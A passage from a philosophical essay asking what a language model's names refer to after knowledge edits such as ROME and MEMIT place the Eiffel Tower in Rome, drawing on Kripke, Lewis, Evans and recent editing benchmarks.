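| And purpose | 0 | 1.00 |

On the cluster theory, the name "Eiffel Tower" starts to refer to the Colosseum at the fourth exchange, or at the third if the builder and the purpose are exchanged first, followed by the city. At the end of the series the model has no false beliefs about either building, only an unusual vocabulary, since everything it says of the "Eiffel Tower" is true of the Colosseum. If the researcher then exchanged the two names as well, the model's output would be the same as before any editing, and no test on its text could detect the edits.

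The cluster theory therefore gives a definite answer where Chisholm found a puzzle, but to a different question. Chisholm asks whether Adam himself could have had Noah's life. The voting rule picks out the real thing that best fits a list of descriptions, and its result would be the same whether or not the Eiffel Tower could have been an amphitheatre.

Chisholm thinks we can allow identity across possible worlds without the final swap only if we suppose that each thing has essential properties, which it keeps in every world where it exists and which nothing else ever has. Somewhere along the series, Adam would lose one of these and no longer be Adam. But Chisholm sees no procedure for finding out which properties are essential, or even whether Adam has any. ROME's essence term might resist the exchange of forms, but only because the method's designers chose to protect the subject's kind.

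The puzzle may not need the gradual steps, though they make it vivid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity* gives a version without them. If Adam and Noah have the same essential properties, then any way one could have been is a way the other could have been. One way Noah could have been is the way he actually was, so Adam could have been that way too. By the same reasoning, Noah could have been the way Adam actually was, and there seems to be no reason why both changes couldn't happen in the same world.

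### Similarity in place of identity

David Lewis's counterpart theory, published in 1968, avoids the chain by holding that each individual, including Adam, exists in only one world. An individual's counterparts are the things in other worlds that resemble it closely enough in important respects. "The Eiffel Tower could have been in Rome" is true if some possible world contains a counterpart of the tower that stands in Rome.

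Resemblance, unlike identity, isn't transitive, so a counterpart of a counterpart may not be a counterpart. Suppose a counterpart has to share at least 0.70 of the weight. After two exchanges in the table, the imagined tower shares exactly 0.70 with the real one, so it is a counterpart. After four, it shares 0.75 with the tower at the second stage, because only height and form have changed since then, so it is a counterpart of that tower. But it shares only 0.45 with the real tower, which is too little to be its counterpart.

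The same reasoning helps with things that have replaceable parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bicycle with three parts that could have started out with any one of them different, but not with two different. If it is the same bicycle in each possible case, two permitted changes in succession give it two different original parts, which is forbidden. Counterpart theory avoids this contradiction. Philosophers who want to keep strict identity have proposed several other solutions but haven't agreed on one.

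Under counterpart theory, an edited model's Roman profile would describe a possible tower, which would count as a counterpart of ours if it were similar enough. A tower that differed only in its city would easily qualify. The profile would then describe a way the Eiffel Tower might have been, although the tower it described would strictly be a different one. This makes it harder to distinguish misdescribing the original from describing something else. It also does not settle what the name actually refers to, because Lewis's theory concerns what is possible for a thing, not how a name comes to stand for it.

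Kripke's objection to counterpart theory uses Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 US presidential election. Kripke argued that if "Humphrey might have won" is about a counterpart who wins, then it is about someone else, and Humphrey could hardly care whether another person, however similar, won in another possible world. Lewis replied in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that it is still Humphrey who might have won, and that the counterpart's victory makes this true of him. Some critics remain unpersuaded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that counterpart theorists keep the ordinary sentence but give it a meaning that speakers never intended.

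Kripke holds that nobody needs a similarity test, because a speaker can stipulate that the story is about Humphrey. A person who says "suppose the Eiffel Tower were in Rome" can do the same. It is less clear that an edit can, because the researcher who types it may well mean the tower in Paris, but ROME's procedure receives only the words. Critics of Kripke ask a similar question about people when they ask what makes a stipulation attach to one thing and not to a rival, such as a person and not that person's body.

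Kripke allows that something like counterparts might be useful for objects made of parts. If one chip of a table had been different, we would still call it the same table, but with too many different chips it would seem to be another one. The relation between the tables could then be vague and intransitive. The partly rebuilt London Bridge in Arizona looks like a case where such a relation would help. Editing a list of attributes is different because it changes no part of the actual tower.

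### What happens when edits share a subject

Nobody seems to have run Chisholm's exchange on a model. The closest experiments make several edits to one subject, and they show that the most widely used editors can't do this reliably.

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces S²RKE, a benchmark that edits several facts about the same subject. It has 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact, an older collection of false facts. For example, the edits to the 2012 film *Double Xposure* place it in Głogów County instead of China, date it to 1910, and lengthen it from 6,300 to 7,200 seconds.

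The researchers compared making several edits to one subject with making the same number of edits to different subjects, using six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters). ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Finetuning and two other methods were hardly affected, though they were generally less effective to begin with. In another test, the first edit in a sequence scored much lower if the last edit had the same subject than if it had a different one, so later edits to a subject damage earlier ones.

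The cause appears to be the key that selects the subject. Duan and colleagues found that the keys for two edits to the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1. ROME requires a key to retrieve exactly the newest value, so the value from an earlier edit is lost unless the search for the new one happens to preserve it.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, found the same problem when MEMIT makes several edits at once. MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with two edits to the same subject and was below 50 percent with ten. When the edits were to different subjects, their number barely affected the success rate.

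MEMIT's update formula explains why. If $n$ edits share a key $k$ and have the target values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, whose average is $\bar{v}$, the formula reduces to

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \frac{nq}{1+nq}\,(\bar{v} - Wk), \qquad q = k^T C^{-1} k.$$

Here $W$ and $\hat{W}$ are the layer's matrix before and after the edits, and $C$ summarises the keys for existing knowledge. The key can retrieve only one value, so that value moves towards the average of all the targets. With two edits, such as a new father and a new employer, the average is halfway between their values and may not produce either answer.

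MEMIT-Merge searches for one value that makes all the new answers probable, instead of finding a separate value for each answer and averaging the values. This recovers much of the loss. The table gives success rates for 100 edits, in percent.

| Model and subjects | MEMIT | MEMIT-Merge | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, one subject | 27 | 51 | 52 |
| GPT-J, different subjects | 100 | 100 | 47 |
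| Llama 3 (8B), one subject | 38 | 71 | 67 |
| Llama 3 (8B), different subjects | 99 | 100 | 73 |

The evidence favours a simpler explanation of these failures than the name losing its bearer. On that reading, the subject keeps fewer of its old attributes as edits accumulate, until the model can no longer keep track of it.

Dong and colleagues varied how similar the keys were. In sentences of the form "John Smith's father is", the name comes first and every edit has the same key. In "The name of the father of John Smith is", the relation comes before the name, so the keys differ somewhat. Edits succeeded least often when the keys were identical and more often as the keys became less similar. Rewording the sentence shouldn't change what "John Smith" refers to, so the interference depends on the similarity of the keys and not on the name's reference.

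The drop is also largely absent with finetuning, which computes no key for the subject. If a hundred new attributes were enough to stop a name from referring to its bearer, they should do so regardless of the editing method.

The measure of success in the S²RKE tests supports the same conclusion. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the original one. When a later edit spoils an earlier one, the original answer is again at least as probable as its replacement. This doesn't show that the model has recovered the old fact, since both answers may be improbable, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the name were coming to refer to a new bearer.

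The MEMIT-Merge experiment edited "John Smith", a bare name that many people share, so the name had no particular bearer even before the edits. Dong and colleagues took 100 facts from Wikidata entries for various people, such as having Dennis Sciama as a doctoral advisor, and attached them all to that name. If every edit had succeeded, the cluster would have fitted no one in particular, and on the strict voting rule the name would refer to nobody.

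To swap the attributes of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, an experimenter would therefore have to keep the edits from interfering with each other. They could restart from the unedited model at each stage, install one, then two, then three or more changes together using merged values or finetuning, and check that the model gives all the intended answers.

To test whether the name switches reference at the fourth exchange, the researcher would have to look at facts that nobody had edited. The prediction comes from applying the voting rule to the model's answers on the list, and even in a clean series those answers would change one at a time, so they couldn't show the switch. If the model suddenly began to mention gladiators or the emperor Vespasian at some stage when asked about the "Eiffel Tower", instead of mentioning them a little more at each stage, that would be evidence that the model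 itself had started to treat the name as a name for the Colosseum.

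## What the edit does to reference if history fixes it

On the cluster theory, a thorough enough edit could make a model's name "Eiffel Tower" refer to Tokyo Tower. Kripke's best-known objection to the theory uses a similar case, in which a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and Kurt Gödel got hold of the manuscript after Schmidt's death and published it as his own. The only thing many people believe about Gödel is that he proved this theorem, so on a cluster theory their name "Gödel" refers to Schmidt. Kripke thinks they have obviously been talking about Gödel all along and giving him credit for someone else's work.

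If Kripke is right, something other than the speaker's descriptions ties a name to its bearer. On the causal-historical theory, that something is the name's history.

### How a name reaches its users

On Kripke's account, the person who introduces a name fixes its reference by pointing at the thing or describing it. Someone who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but couldn't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann still refers to Feynman when using his name, because the name was passed along a chain of speakers that goes back to Feynman himself.

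A speaker who learns the name must also intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to his pet aardvark, he hasn't joined the chain that leads back to the emperor. This condition causes most of the difficulty in applying the account to language models, which may have no intentions.

### Supposing that the tower is in Rome

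On Kripke's view names are rigid, and a comparison with a description shows what this means. "The tallest tower in Paris might have been in Rome" has two readings:

$$\exists x\,(Dx \wedge \Diamond Rx) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Diamond\,\exists x\,(Dx \wedge Rx)$$

Here $D$ means "is the tallest tower in Paris", $R$ means "is in Rome", and $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that". The left-hand reading is true, because the tower that is in fact the tallest in Paris could have stood elsewhere. The right-hand reading is false, because nothing could be both the tallest tower in Paris and in Rome. "The Eiffel Tower might have been in Rome" has only one reading, $\Diamond Re$, where $e$ is the tower itself. Kripke uses contrasts like this to argue that a name is not an abbreviation for a description.

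People stipulate possible situations rather than discover them, so nobody has to identify the Eiffel Tower in an imagined situation by its properties. The prompt "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is such a stipulation. Its writer learned the name from other speakers, so the prompt is already about the tower in Paris before the model generates a word. In-context edits did better than ROME on RippleEdits, but on Kripke's view that doesn't show that they preserve reference better.

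If history fixes reference, the model's text is still about the same tower after a parametric edit, but it is a false statement rather than a supposition.

### Edits to location, origin and kind

Rigidity doesn't settle which suppositions about the tower are possible. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argues that a thing's origin is essential to it. A table made from one block of wood could not have been made from a different block or from ice, and Queen Elizabeth II could not have had different parents. A thing's kind seems essential too. If the block had been made into a vase, that table would never have existed.

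An edit to the tower's location therefore describes a real possibility, since Eiffel's company could have put up the same iron in Rome. An edit that changed the iron it was made from, or made it a river, would describe something that could not have been true of it. An edit to the builder is a less clear case, because another company could perhaps have assembled the same iron.

This affects which answers a ripple test should count as correct. In RippleEdits, for example, editing a person's mother should also change their siblings and aunts. That rule makes sense if the edit corrects a mistake, since people can discover that they were wrong about whose child someone is. But if the edit means "suppose this person had been born to someone else", it has no right answers on Kripke's view, because no such situation is possible.

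The name keeps its bearer in all these cases, just as the belief that Shakespeare was a committee is still about Shakespeare.

### Whether a language model can join the chain

Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* describes a student called Luke who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads a one-sentence article stating that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts the claim to a friend. The proof was Gödel's, so Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is false. His text is still about Peano, whereas an ant trail in the sand that happened to spell out the same sentence would not be about anyone.

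A language model trained on that article would be in Luke's position if it belonged to the same speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models belong, partly because membership may require an implicit intention, such as a child has, to use words as others do. An edited model has far more information than Luke, because besides the one implanted falsehood about the tower, it has what it learned from a large amount of ordinary text.

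Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a model's words could refer even if the model has no intentions and belongs to no community. In their example, a page of a biography blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, and the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They call this derivative reference because it depends on the reference of the original.

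Unlike a copier, a model also produces new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald therefore imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". They count this as false but meaningful, because the name traces back to human uses and the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original sentence. RippleEdits makes false edits in much the same way, by replacing the object of one triple with an object from another. By the same reasoning, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would be false but still about the Eiffel Tower.

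Koch argues that models meet a version of Kripke's condition even if they have no mental states. Koch distinguishes learning a name from using it later. When a speaker learns a name, something has to ensure that the speaker's use will continue the earlier one. After that, it is enough that the speaker doesn't intend to use the name differently. People meet the first requirement by forming an intention. Koch argues that models meet it by design, because engineers build them to apply words as the training texts do. Models without intentions also meet the second requirement, because they can't intend to use the name differently.

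Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, disputes the claim about design. Models represent words as vectors, which isn't how people appear to learn language, and they can't do many things that people do with words, such as describing a beach ball in front of them. Green proposes a simpler account based on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, an utterance that is sensitive to grammar. A person can say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without understanding it, and the words keep their usual meaning, whereas dust that settles into the shape of that sentence contains no words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so on this view the names in their text refer as usual.

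Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that the claim was about what engineers build models to do, and that it doesn't matter how the models do it. Kripke's condition is meant to exclude speakers who break with an existing practice, which people are free to do but models aren't. Koch also argues that grammar is too weak to link a name to its bearer. If he made up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happened to have it, he wouldn't have referred to that person, however good his grammar. Green could answer that an established name gets its reference from the public language, but then the history of the public language explains the reference.

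Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that training connects a model to any historical chain that could fix what its names refer to. The training texts supply only data about which words follow which, so training makes no more use of what the writers meant than counting "and" in philosophy books does of what Kant meant. Wheeler thinks a model's names refer because designers build it to give true answers, much as a thermostat's display is meant to show the temperature, and that purpose gives its text a meaning. Inside the model, names work more or less as Searle thought, as bundles of descriptions.

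The photocopier is a problem for this argument because it doesn't process a page as sentences either, yet its copies still refer. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the idea that a word's history can explain how it refers. In their view, it is people who refer, using words, and their mental states make this possible. Readers take Luke's text to be about Peano because their own picture of the world connects the name with him. They add that causal histories suit only a narrow class of words. It is hard to identify the object at the start of the chain for "democracy", or to say where a model is when it writes "here".

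"Eiffel Tower" belongs to the narrow class of names for which Baggio and Murphy call the externalist claim valid. But they later write that neither language models nor their words can refer, and the two statements are hard to reconcile.

### Following an edit through

If models can inherit reference, one can trace the name "Eiffel Tower" through a ROME edit.

1. *Training.* People who had the name from earlier speakers wrote about the tower, and the model learned the name from their text. No later event changes this.
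2. *The request.* A researcher, or a program that draws on Wikidata, writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This is one more use of the name with its ordinary reference.
3. *The weight change.* ROME computes a key from the name and changes what the key retrieves.
4. *The output.* The model produces the name in new sentences, and the name still traces back to the training text.

The default verdict is therefore that the name denotes the original tower and that the model's text misdescribes it.

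It is doubtful that the weight change is a link in the chain, because nobody learns or passes on a name when a formula alters a matrix. The nearest human case might be an operation that leaves a patient convinced that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The patient learned the name in the ordinary way years before, so it would still refer to the tower, and the patient would be wrong about where the tower is. An edit can likewise leave the chain between a name and its bearer intact.

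Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a harder case. Engineers train a network to recognise photographs of Pacific black ducks. They then run a program that uses a description of how eider ducks look to adjust the network's weights until it reliably picks out eiders. The network's training data never included an eider. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether its reports are about eiders, and suspect that many such questions have no answer until people decide how to treat these systems.

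The duck case differs from the tower edit in two ways. The engineers wanted to change what the network detects, whereas a researcher who edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome usually wants a different answer about the same tower. The network's reports also now vary with the presence of eiders, while nothing in Rome affects the edited model's output.

An edit poses some difficulty for Koch's argument, which relies on engineers building models to use words as the training texts do. Koch concedes in a footnote that engineers could train a system to deviate from human usage, and an editor makes a model deviate on purpose. However, saying false things with a name is different from giving the name to something else. Liars and misinformed people often say false things with a name while remaining in the chain of use that links it to its bearer.

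### What the editor had in mind

Suppose a replica of the Eiffel Tower stands in a Roman park and the neighbours call it "the Eiffel Tower" too. An editor who means the replica types the same triple as one who means the tower in Paris. ROME produces the same weights from the same triple and random texts. If the editor's intention helps determine reference, two models with identical weights refer to different things.

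People who think that history fixes reference can accept this in principle. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people there have the same beliefs about "water" as people on Earth, yet their word refers to a different substance. It remains open whether what an editor was thinking is the right sort of history, and the accounts above suggest different answers.

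| Account | What ties the model's name to a thing | Would it matter that the editor meant the replica? |
|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Causal descent from human uses | Probably not, since copying needs no supervision |
| Koch | A design that continues earlier uses | Perhaps, since the editor is changing the design |
| Green | The name's conventional meaning | No, since one speaker can't change a convention |
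| Wheeler | The designers' purposes | Probably, if an editor counts as a designer |
| Baggio and Murphy | The mental states of people | Only if readers know about it |

Cappelen and Dever face the same choice with SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates borrowers. Its outputs mean "high risk" because programmers trained it on cases they had labelled high risk. If some labels are wrong, its outputs might stand for whatever the labelled cases have in common, or for what the programmers meant by the label. Cappelen and Dever recommend choosing the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge.

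They adapt this rule from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In his example, Alex believes that faces reveal character, looks at Bea and forms several beliefs about "her". All of them are false of Bea, but they happen to be true of a stranger in New Zealand. If "she" referred to whoever made the most of Alex's beliefs true, it would refer to the stranger, which is absurd. Alex knows that Bea is in front of him and knows nothing about the stranger.

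The rule favours the tower in Paris. A reader who takes the edited model's text to be about that tower can still learn who built it and when from the facts the edit left intact. Taking the text to be about the replica would teach the reader little, because the model's information didn't come from the replica.

Giving the name a second bearer would take more than a private intention. Green considers a model whose training data contain many mentions of Aristotle the philosopher and many of Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate. The name is then ambiguous, and context usually shows which man is meant. One edit is unlikely to make "Eiffel Tower" ambiguous in this way, but finetuning on thousands of documents about the replica might. A user can also do it within one conversation by announcing that "the Eiffel Tower" will mean the replica. Koch notes that a reference acquired through chat messages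 normally stays in that chat.

The editor could also mean a fictional tower, since Kripke allows that a present intention to speak fictionally can override a name's history. "Santa Claus" goes back to a real saint, but children who use the name aren't talking about the saint. The editor would have to invent another tower and give it the name. Just telling a story wouldn't be enough, because stories can use names for real places, as the Sherlock Holmes stories do with London.

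The problem doesn't arise in most benchmark edits, because a program picked the false object and nobody had a replica or an imaginary tower in mind.

### Madagascar

Gareth Evans's *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) presents a counterexample to the view that a simple chain of use fixes what a name refers to. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. He meant to use the name as others did, and so did everyone who learned it from him. An unbroken chain of such intentions leads back to the mainland, yet the name now refers to the island.

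Evans concludes that the important causal link runs from the thing to the information speakers associate with the name. The name refers to the dominant source of that information, even if the information isn't true of that source. If a surveyor mismeasures the Eiffel Tower and people repeat the figure, the tower is still the source of the false figure.

Another of Evans's cases shows the shift happening slowly. A young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves a Scottish village. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the few old people who remember the young man mistake the stranger for him. When they call the hermit "Turnip", they still mean the young man, so they are wrong about who the hermit is. The younger villagers pick up the name, but everything they know about "Turnip" comes from watching the hermit. Once the old people have died, the name refers to the hermit.

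One can put Evans's idea in a form that resembles the voting rule of the cluster theory. If item $i$ of the information has weight $w_i$, a candidate $y$ gets

$$D(y) = \sum_i w_i\,[\,\text{item } i \text{ came from } y\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the item came from $y$ and 0 otherwise. The cluster theory counts the items that are true of $y$, and Evans counts the items that $y$ caused. (The weights can't just measure quantity, because Evans thinks that some information matters more to speakers' interest in the thing.)

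This changes the result for Tokyo Tower, because on Evans's view information that merely happens to fit an object doesn't count toward reference. Tokyo Tower gets a share only if the model starts to associate the name with information that came from Tokyo Tower, such as a height it learned from texts about that building.

The claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome didn't come from any tower. A researcher made it up, or a program drew "Rome" from a list. We could ignore invented claims when deciding what a name refers to, in which case "Eiffel Tower" still clearly refers to the tower in Paris, the source of nearly all the other information associated with the name. Or we could count them against every candidate, so that a name with mostly invented information refers to nothing.

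A single edit gives the same verdict either way, but synthetic document finetuning might not, since it can add thousands of invented details. Kripke's example of Jonah supports ignoring those details when deciding what a name refers to. Some biblical scholars think Jonah was a real prophet and almost everything in the story about him is legend. If they are right, the legend is still about him, although he did none of the things in it. Documents about the tower's move to Rome similarly look like a legend about a real tower.

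The result also depends on whose information counts. In Koch's adaptation of Evans to language models, it is the information held by the people who wrote the training texts. Editing one model doesn't change that information, so the referent stays the same whatever the model outputs. If the edited model's information counts instead, an edit can change the dominant source of that information, and with it the referent.

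### Whether any ripple result could count against the verdict

If history alone fixes reference, an edited model's "Eiffel Tower" refers to the tower in Paris no matter how many ripple tests the model passes. The tests then measure how well a model understands a subject and provide no evidence about what its words refer to.

Defenders of the theory can accept this. A geography examiner assumes, rather than tests, that a pupil's word "Paris" refers to Paris, since otherwise the pupil's mistakes wouldn't be about Paris. Baggio and Murphy similarly argue that if "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano referred to nobody, no one could call the biography's errors false.

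Others may still think that ripple test results bear on reference. Putnam suggested that a speaker needs a minimal stereotype to use a word, such as knowing that an elm is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar requirement and think language models would have little difficulty meeting it, since connections between words are what such models learn best. Edits are a harder case because they damage those connections. If there is a minimum, a model that gives "New York" as the tower's colour may be closer to it than one that gives the wrong country. Ripple tests could then detect a collapse of reference, though not a gradual loss.

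Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a chain may connect a name to its bearer but thinks this explains too little, because it doesn't show how a model brings up the French capital in one context and Paris, Texas, in another. Rhee argues that reference depends on a "referential profile", a structured pattern of distinctions, corrections and inferences, and that people judge what others refer to by observing such patterns. Ripple tests examine this sort of pattern, but Luke would do badly on most of it and still refer to Peano. The profile seems to be better evidence of how well a speaker keeps track of a thing than of whether the speaker's word refers to it.

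Ripple results bear more definitely on reference under Evans's theory, provided that the model's own information counts toward fixing it. Researchers would have to look at the wrong answers as well as the score. If an edited model gives the tower a new builder, height and date that all belong to one other tower, the other tower may be becoming the dominant source of the model's information. If the wrong answers belong to many different things, or to nothing, no other object is becoming dominant.

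History may also determine what a model's words refer to without determining what its hidden states refer to. When the photocopier prints "Eiffel Tower", the words refer to the tower, but nothing inside the machine does. A hidden state must meet some further condition to refer. Rhee describes a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, on which the state must carry information about the thing and must have acquired the function of carrying it through a history of selection.

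The key that ROME computes from the name could meet this standard, since training on texts about the tower helped shape it. The value that ROME inserts carries no information about where the tower is, because an optimiser chose it to make "Rome" probable. Experiments with other names and descriptions of the tower can test whether the key's function is to track the tower or only to recognise a string of words.
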